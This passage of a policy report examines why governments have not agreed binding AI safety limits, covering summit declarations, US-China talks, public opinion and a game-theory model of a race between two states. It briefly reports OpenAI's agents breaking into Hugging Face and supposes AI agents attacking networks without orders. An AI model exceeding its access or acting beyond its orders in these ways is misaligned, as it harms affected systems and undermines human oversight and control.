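# Why governments have been slow to negotiate on AI safety: political will, public awareness and expert disagreement

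## What have governments agreed on AI safety so far?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who worry about it mostly fear that someone could misuse a capable system, for example to make a biological weapon, or that the system itself could act against its makers' intentions and prove impossible to stop. The second danger would become harder to rule out as AI approached superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. AI researchers disagree sharply about how likely either danger is.

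The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, the third winner and at the time Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the leading AI companies, also signed, as did hundreds of academics, engineers and public figures, including Bill Gates and several professors at Chinese universities. The statement gives no probability of extinction and endorses no policy,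 so one signatory could want a treaty and another only more research. The list is good evidence that many experts take the risk seriously, but not that they agree on a remedy.

Three and a half years later, no treaty limits the development of advanced AI. One reason may be that leaders have little political will, meaning readiness to give up money, votes or national advantage to get an agreement. Another may be low awareness. Awareness here means knowing that AI is said to pose a catastrophic risk, whether or not one believes it. It differs from salience, which is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. For example, a voter may know about the extinction statement and agree with it, but still choose a candidate based on petrol prices.

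People also blame a "lack of consensus", which can refer to two things. One is expert disagreement, where AI researchers differ over how likely catastrophe is and what to do about it. The other is a perception gap between what experts think and what the public or lawmakers believe experts think. More research might narrow expert disagreement, but the perception gap could close without it if people learned what experts already say.

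### Four levels of commitment

Commitments on AI safety vary in strength. In the weakest, governments sign a statement that a risk exists but take on no duty. In a voluntary pledge, a government or company announces what it will do but can stop without breaking any law. A binding limit is a legal duty not to build or use certain AI systems. The strongest commitments add verification, which lets countries check that others are keeping the agreement.

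Sorted this way, the record since 2023 looks as follows.

| Agreement | United States | China | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | signed | signed | acknowledgement |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | most leading companies | one company | voluntary pledge |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | signed | outside | legally binding, but with no limit on what anyone may build |
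| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | refused | signed | acknowledgement, with little on catastrophe |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | later opposed the panel's membership | in favour | machinery for evidence and talks |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | endorsed | endorsed | voluntary pledge, mostly on other subjects |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | absent at launch | absent at launch | acknowledgement and request |
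| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | agreed | agreed | voluntary pledge |
| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | agreed orally | agreed, by the American account | voluntary pledge, unwritten |

Nothing in the table is a binding limit on advanced AI, with or without verification.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there recognising a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to keep meeting and to build a shared scientific picture of the risks, but made no commitments about what their companies could build.

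The meetings did produce some institutions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists government AI safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. It also counts contributions from 33 countries to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio chaired. These bodies test models and summarise research, but none of them can order a company to stop.

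At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made commitments that went further on paper than any government's had. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own threshold, judges whether it has crossed it, and can rewrite its framework at any time. At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the next meeting.

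The next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. The French hosts had replaced "safety" with "action" in the title, and about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused for almost opposite reasons, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to governments' positions. Vice President JD Vance warned at the meeting against heavy regulation and what he called hand-wringing about safety. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

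The next summit, the AI Impact Summit, was held in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, more than at Bletchley and this time including the United States. Most of the text concerns access to AI, skills and economic development, and less of it is about catastrophe than in the Bletchley declaration. All of its commitments are voluntary.

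### A binding convention and a UN panel

Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess whether some uses of AI call for a ban or moratorium, but they need not impose one. The treaty excludes national defence, and parties may also exempt their national security work. A government could therefore comply fully and still allow a company to train an AI system of any power.

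A framework convention can start with loosely worded duties that countries later make more specific through protocols, as they did after signing the UN climate convention in the 1990s. Some legal scholars recommend the same design for AI safety, because a convention can set firm duties where governments have the will and technical knowledge, and leave the rest vague.

The United Nations has focused on gathering evidence and hosting discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with forty expert members, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel may only inform governments, not prescribe policy, but the United States still voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026.

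The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The brief covered AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) reports that the experts warned existing safeguards were "unravelling". That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

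### The September appeal at the United Nations

On the day the brief came out, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal in New York, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is on the Finnish president's website. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Press reports gave the number of countries as 22. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

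The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, since no signatory promised to pass a law. This was the first time so many heads of government had asked for verification, though only as something to explore.

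Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, and that the signatories had created no agency and named no threshold. The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down. Stubb told Politico, in an interview reported in Greek by enikos.gr's *AI*, that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He would like it to be part of the UN but was leaving this open so that nobody would reject the idea for that reason alone.

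During a week of speeches, President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, while UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and France's Emmanuel Macron for stronger controls. On the Wednesday, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed the speeches but wanted laws that would license developers, make executives criminally liable and halt work on AI that improves itself.

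### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so an agreement without these two governments would leave out most of the models it was meant to limit. Their officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting.

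Under Trump the talks restarted in May 2026, around his state visit to China. Beijing then confirmed a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), which reported that both sides were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare a summit. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of national security incidents involving AI, as The Business Times reported in *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. The AI agenda did not include export controls on chips, the two countries' most obvious point of conflict. The governments had agreed to talk but had not yet agreed on which dangers to discuss. A day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols "so both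 sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers are", and suggested uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers as candidates (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two presidents discussed machines that surpass humans. In the Chinese account, described in Stan's *Always under human control* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue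 and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what either side would have to tell the other. Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's AI agents attacked the other's networks without orders, but it doesn't restrict the systems that might cause the incident.

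Trump ruled out any such restriction on the last day of the visit, telling reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led China by a year or more and that he was not looking to share the technology. China's government was no keener to slow down. Its Foreign Ministry had already dismissed American executives' calls to pace development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times.

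Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced American chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing protested.

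Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to Chinese state media, Xi's position was that the two countries should guard together against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

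The missing text matters because Bessent described the agreement in two ways within one interview. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The narrower wording would allow a drone to pick its own target in a small engagement. Under either wording, an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds might count as involved. The 2024 Biden-Xi understanding was put in writing, though it covered only nuclear weapons.

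On 20 November, Trump told reporters at the White House that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, and found no detail on what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. VOA reports that in Shenzhen that same week, Trump had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two positions are consistent if he objects to international bodies rather than to limits themselves, but this is a guess until the governments publish something.

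### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The next chance comes when the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump and Xi are likely to talk there, for the fourth time since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek report that draws on the Associated Press. A broad AI agreement among all the members looks much less likely. The American hosts have cut back the G20's programme, and sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that the summit would serve mainly as the setting for the two leaders' conversation.

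Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and plans a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*, which cites Reuters. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during the presidency. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, an announcement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

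Støre had said in September that he hoped the British presidency would take up the Nordic appeal, and the two lists overlap considerably. The G20 also includes the United States and China, neither of which had joined the September appeal. Its declarations have no legal force, so the compact would at best be a voluntary pledge by the countries that matter most. Members normally adopt declarations by consensus, so an American or Chinese objection could leave the text with little substance.

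### What a binding limit would contain

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a conditional AI safety treaty. It is a useful yardstick because it is specific and stops short of a ban. Development could continue unless public evaluators found the risk unacceptable.

The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would cover projects that train a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. This number is measurable, and models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. Chips and data centres are also easier to monitor than code because they are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk, and earlier treaty proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25. Under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, the safety institutes would set the threshold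 and revise it as better algorithms achieved the same results with less computation.

For models above the threshold, safety institutes or other public bodies would run tests at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check the company's risk management and its security against theft. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, its government would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian projects, and the authors think it could work only if the United States and China joined.

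Verification would combine several methods. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs records and financial intelligence the most feasible, followed by remote sensing of data centres and then on-site inspections. They rank tracking devices inside chips last because these need more research and might require replacing hardware already in use.

Several of these parts exist in a voluntary form. Companies set their own risk thresholds after the Seoul summit, and the British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 with the companies' consent. No agreement yet provides a legal duty to pause, an outside assessor, or a way for the United States and China to check on each other. In 2025 the Trump administration also changed the role of the American institute, one of the proposed assessors, and removed the word "safety" from its name.

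The plan also has technical weaknesses, as its proponents concede. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and specialists disagree about whether to count the computation that a model uses after its initial training. Tests for dangerous skills are still immature. A model that shows no sign of a skill in testing is probably safe in that respect, but one that does show it may or may not be able to do harm in the real world, and the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Because the tests are inconclusive, it matters who bears the burden of proof. Some researchers would let development continue until a test convincingly showed danger. Others would require companies to demonstrate safety first, as in other high-risk industries, although nobody yet knows how to do this for advanced AI.

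Other scholars in the review doubt that any treaty is feasible in the near term, given great-power rivalry and slow ratification. They would build on declarations, standards and overlapping institutions, in the hope that shared norms will eventually lead to law. The evidence since Bletchley is mixed: governments have reached non-binding agreements, even between Washington and Beijing, but none has yet led to a binding limit. Scholefield and colleagues accept that their treaty may have to wait until the public and policymakers see the risk differently, and that people may respond only once AI has done concrete harm.

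## Why might a government that accepts the risk still refuse limits?

Some leaders refuse limits on AI because they don't believe the warnings, but others repeat the warnings and refuse limits anyway. In the summer of 2026 Xi Jinping, who wants AI kept under human control, called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported that China's internet regulator updated its safety framework in September, and that the framework stresses the need to watch whether AI could outgrow human control. Yet the Chinese government has not offered to slow its own companies down, and it criticised the American executives who proposed slowing theirs.

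In March 2026, the London policy institute Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which describes four barriers to coordination. The United States and China put national advantage first. International institutions have little power to enforce anything. Private companies have far more money, expertise and information than the governments that would regulate them. And countries increasingly disagree about basic facts, including what counts as credible evidence. The paper concludes that binding coordination on many aspects of AI is "close to impossible" at present.

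### Washington's reasons

Donald Trump's main argument concerns China. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. When reporters asked Trump about it the next day, he said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", and suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). This is a serious argument if the country in front has room to be careful and the country behind has to accept whatever its rival builds.

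Trump did not fully accept the risk, though. He told the same reporters that "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen". Mint reported that a day later, in a call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he called the whole thing a "hoax". So he refused limits partly because of rivalry with China and partly because he doubted the risk.

Trump's tone changed in November, after midterm elections in which his party lost ground. He told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails and was open to working on them with Democrats, but he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He said China had no such restrictions (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). That is wrong as a general claim, because Chinese companies have had to pass a government security assessment since 2023 before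 offering a chatbot to the public. His claim is more defensible if he meant limits on how capable a model may become, which neither country has. Ten days after speaking to CBS, in the Shenzhen speech in which he rejected "globalist regulation", he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements".

American officials disagree about how large the country's AI lead over China is. In June David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put it at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Trump put it at a year or more and reached much the same conclusion: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News). Either estimate can therefore be a reason not to slow down, since the country might lose a small lead and would be giving something away if it had a large one.

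Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treats the American lead in AI as a safety measure. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the agreement on military decisions would not affect the competition (The Straits Times). Someone who thinks this way can take AI risk seriously and still conclude that the United States should speed up.

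Trump's allies also suspect the executives' motives, and dismissed the September appeal as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The suspicion is reasonable, since strict rules tend to favour large companies that can afford to comply. But a company can benefit from a rule that is also needed, so the executives' motives don't show whether the danger is real.

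### Beijing's reasons

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered Amodei's proposal on 14 September, saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that everyone should promote open and inclusive development (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, from the state outlet Global Times, translates "fear-mongering" as "spreading threat narratives" and reports that the question to Guo mentioned both the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security. Guo may have been objecting to that claim at least as much as to the calls for a slowdown.

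Amodei wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they would have time to slow down, and the usual way to keep that lead is to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Chinese officials therefore heard a proposal in which the United States would slow a little and China would stay behind. In an editorial quoted by Mint, the Global Times called the proposal a "silent AI Cold War" and said that its true purpose was to curb China's development. The newspaper also argued that cutting China out of global innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

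China's minister of state security made a similar case in a journal run by the internet regulator. He called AI a new arena for strategic rivalry between great powers and accused some countries of using national security as a pretext to restrict others' access to technology, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian-language report that draws on the Washington Post.

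The Chinese government also has economic reasons to refuse limits, because it sees AI as an important tool for growth and national power. Chinese AI executives, unlike several American ones, have generally not asked for a slowdown, so Chinese leaders face less pressure from their own industry to reconsider.

Each government suspects that the other is involved in the warnings about AI. Trump told Huang that the people who wanted to stop AI might include China, and Chinese state media described the same warnings as an American plot against China.

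### Shared danger, private gain

Economists would expect countries to do too little about AI safety even if they trusted each other. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare AI safety to a stable climate. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, including countries that did nothing to reduce it, and one country's benefit takes nothing away from another's. But a country that limits its own AI development bears the whole burden of doing so. Each country is therefore tempted to free-ride, which means leaving others to reduce the risk.

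A member of a group may still provide a shared benefit alone if it is large enough to gain from doing so. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might do this for AI, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. The United States has enough at stake to justify a good deal of safety spending whatever others do. Slowing down alone is harder to justify, because a rival could use the time to catch up. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting separately may still set off a race.

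### A race between two states, with invented numbers

Suppose two states each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. The numbers here are invented. If no catastrophe happens, each state earns 3 when both hold back and 2 when both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each state loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A catastrophe can't happen if both hold back. Its probability is q if one state races and 1.25q if both do, because competition leaves less time for safety.

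On average, then, a lone racer gets 5 − 100q and its rival gets −100q. If both race, each gets 2 − 125q.

| Average payoff to a state | q = 1% | q = 4% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| It holds back while the other races | −1 | −4 | −10 |
| Both race | 0.75 | −3 | −10.5 |

If the other state holds back, racing is the better choice when 5 − 100q is more than 3, which means q is below 2%. If the other state races, racing is the better choice when 2 − 125q is more than −100q, which means q is below 8%. The second threshold is higher because the rival has already created most of the danger. Joining the race adds only a quarter to the risk and gives the state a share of the gains.

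Each state races when q is below 2% and holds back when q is above 8%, regardless of what the other does. At 1%, each gets a payoff of 0.75, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

When the risk is between 2% and 8%, each state holds back only if the other does. At 4%, neither state would break a working agreement, because racing alone would give it 1 instead of 3. Neither would leave an existing race either, because stopping alone would give it −4 instead of −3. Both situations are stable, so the states could get stuck in the race even though both would do better under an agreement.

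Now suppose one state believes that q is 1%, the other believes it is 4%, and each knows what the other believes. The first races whatever the second does. The second would prefer that both held back, but it knows the first won't, so it races too. Persuading one government has not changed what either of them does. If the second state raised its estimate to 10%, it would hold back, but the first would still race.

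Both states could also put the risk at 4% and race anyway, if each wrongly thought the other put it at 1%. To avoid this, they need something close to common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on.

Each state also needs confidence that the other is holding back. At 4%, holding back is worthwhile for a state that thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do the same. At 2.5%, it would have to be about 73% sure. A promise provides little confidence, because even a state that doesn't plan to hold back wants its rival to do so. In this example, awareness helps only if both states share it, and in the middle range they also need verification.

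A larger prize makes agreement harder. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the real competition as one for AI that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match. If the prize for racing alone is 15 instead of 5, a state whose rival holds back does better by racing as long as q is below 12%. The 8% threshold stays the same because it depends on what happens when both race. Below 8%, each state now races whatever the other does, including at 4%, where both would previously have kept an agreement. Between 8% and 12%, each state wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Verification alone would not help in that range, since a state that confirmed its rival's restraint would have a reason to race. The agreement would also have to penalise racing or share out the gains from AI.

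A leader who expects to leave office soon may behave like one who thinks the risk is low. If a leader counts only half the harm of a catastrophe, because it would probably happen under a successor, both original thresholds double, to 4% and 16%. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but his departure matters less if the most dangerous systems arrive before then, as some of the people building them expect.

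The example leaves out several things that opponents of limits care about. It assumes that two states do better by holding back even if AI is perfectly safe. Many people instead expect faster development to bring medical and economic benefits that would make holding back a loss. If each state earned 6 when both raced and there was no catastrophe, racing would be better for both than holding back together as long as q was below 2.4%. The example also treats both racers as equally careful. An American official who thought a Chinese project was several times more dangerous than an American one would have another reason to race.

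### Would slowing down lose the lead?

The answer affects how much a country gives up by holding back alone. Amodei accepted that, without an agreement, democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead allows. If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States has more room to slow down than this suggests. Going by public release dates, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. But Chinese companies make part of their progress by following closely behind. They train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and copy methods that American companies have already paid to discover. The essay estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, mainly because the leading American companies have about 16 times as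 much computing power.

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. The essay considers two policies. Limiting the computing power that companies use, or their use of AI to automate AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models for longer safety testing would roughly preserve the lead and might widen it, although it would not slow the underlying research. Either way, the United States could regulate without first getting a deal with China.

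The estimate of how much Chinese companies gain by copying is based on little evidence, and the gain may be shrinking. Anthropic says its new protections have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections last, China should fall further behind. But its progress would also depend less on American progress, so each month of American delay would shrink the American lead by more.

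A larger lead might not persuade Washington to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how big a lead the United States would need before slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Many wanted stricter export controls first, so that the country could be more comfortable about slowing down later. Qian thinks the required lead keeps growing because people add other Chinese strengths to the comparison. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn this into AI progress without advanced chips. People also worry that Chinese researchers are returning home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

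Qian's evidence about Washington comes from conversations, but it fits with Sacks and Trump drawing similar conclusions from very different estimates of America's lead over China. If Qian is right, a policy of getting ahead first can postpone regulation indefinitely. It also makes an agreement harder to reach, because the export controls meant to make Americans comfortable are the ones Chinese officials cite as proof of bad faith.

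### The difficulty of checking

Verification would help most in the middle range of the example, but an inspector who could examine a trained model closely might be able to steal it. The model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its companies' weights and training processes. The American government would probably object too, given Trump's reluctance to "open it up".

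This objection doesn't rule out methods that work without access to a model, such as the customs records and remote sensing that Scholefield and colleagues propose. These can show roughly how much computing power a country has, but they are less useful for showing how the country uses it. Even estimating the amount is hard, because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, and ChinaTalk mentions smuggling as another way to get them. A treaty would at least oblige both sides to declare their chips, which export controls do not.

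Governments that cooperate on safety research may also strengthen their rivals by sharing safety measures. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some of these measures make AI more capable, or need advanced capabilities to work.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect if it is fast. If a state could detect cheating within weeks and restart its own programme before the cheater got far ahead, the prize for racing alone would fall from 5 towards the 2 that each state earns when both race. Once the prize fell below 3, even a state that saw no risk would do better by keeping the agreement.

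### Middle powers and weak institutions

Most countries have no company at the frontier, so a limit on the most capable models would have little direct effect on them. Their governments worry more about being left out. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, many developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI technology, and put access to computing power and data ahead of writing their own rules. The British government promised AI regulation but has concentrated on attracting American investment. The European Union has shifted from safety towards "competitiveness", under pressure from industry and for fear of an American backlash. During negotiations on its AI Act, France and Germany weakened the requirements for the general-purpose models on which companies build other products.

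These governments hope for growth that is far from certain. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's cautious estimate that AI will raise productivity by around 0.5% over ten years. A finance minister who expects much more will be reluctant to accept rules that might send investment elsewhere.

Several middle powers have become bolder since March. Germany and Canada both joined the September appeal at the United Nations, and in Shenzhen the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk" (AFP). But the companies they want to restrain are mostly American and Chinese, so their support is better evidence that they are willing to speak up than of what they would give up themselves.

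International bodies can't make up for this. The UN generally can't override its members on technology, and the need for consensus can weaken its texts, as it does the G20's. National regulators are short of money and expertise. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it gave the institute £100 million over two years, less than the major AI companies spend in a week, according to a Chatham House paper. Regulators also often rely on what the companies choose to tell them. This weakens international agreements too, because a government that can't tell whether its own companies are obeying a limit can't credibly promise another government that they will.

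### Negotiating at home

The race example treats each state as a single decision-maker. In a 1988 article, the political scientist Robert Putnam instead described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other and each also has to get the result accepted at home by legislators, officials, interest groups and voters. Putnam called the set of agreements a country would accept its win-set. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

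The American and Chinese presidents could both worry about AI and want a treaty to limit it, yet still fail to get one. A US president can ratify a treaty only with the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. Suppose enough senators would approve a limit only if inspectors could examine Chinese models, and China's leaders would accept a limit only if inspectors could not. No treaty would then be acceptable to both countries.

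A small win-set can also be useful. A president who can truthfully say "the Senate will never pass that" may get a better offer from the other side. But if both sides do this, there may be no deal that both can accept. Putnam also distinguished between a leader who breaks a promise deliberately and one who can't get it approved at home, and the other government has to worry about both.

American voters do not look like the main obstacle to limits. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten said keeping humans in control was an important priority for government, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. The poll didn't ask whether people would accept a treaty with China or what they would give up for one, so it shows only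 that a president could probably propose limits without much public resistance.

The Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties is harder to get around. Garekar reports that Congress was divided and inactive on AI in September. A president can avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president can cancel it. The United States has also left climate agreements and the World Health Organization, so Xi would have reason to doubt that an American promise on AI would outlast the president who made it.

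Xi Jinping needs cooperation from security officials who describe AI as an arena of great-power rivalry, and from companies that the government is counting on for growth, even though he doesn't face competitive elections or an independent legislature. Outsiders know little about how arguments over AI limits go in Beijing, so American negotiators can only guess which agreements he could get accepted at home.

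### Is binding coordination close to impossible?

The Chatham House paper calls binding coordination "close to impossible" and elsewhere "difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions", though it allows for limited cooperation in narrow areas. Events since then have supported the second, softer wording. Nine months later there is still no binding limit, and both governments have given reasons close to those in the paper.

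The stronger version has less support. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and human involvement in military decisions while their governments were fighting over chips. Both governments gave up little, but the agreements show that the rivalry does not block every agreement. The paper also says that the United States has "no incentive" to limit its industry by treaty because it can regulate at home. But a treaty would also limit other countries' industries, whereas American law can't stop a Chinese company from causing a catastrophe that kills Americans. In the race example, a state that regulates only itself would still suffer from any catastrophe its rival caused.

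Opposition from companies has also become less of a barrier. Wilkinson and colleagues expected companies to resist costly rules. In September, however, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory supported a coordinated slowdown, and the American and Chinese governments objected. Companies may still fight particular laws, but governments can no longer say that the whole industry opposes slowing down.

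According to the paper, it may take a crisis to break the deadlock. The race example suggests that a change in leaders' beliefs could also do it, but how much this would help depends on what they believe now. Trump's talk of a "hoax" suggests that he puts the risk very low. Xi's view is harder to infer. A leader who thought the risk was 4% and expected the United States to race would do the same as one who thought it was 1%, so we can't infer much about how worried Xi is from China's refusal to slow down.

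## How far do AI experts agree about catastrophic risk?

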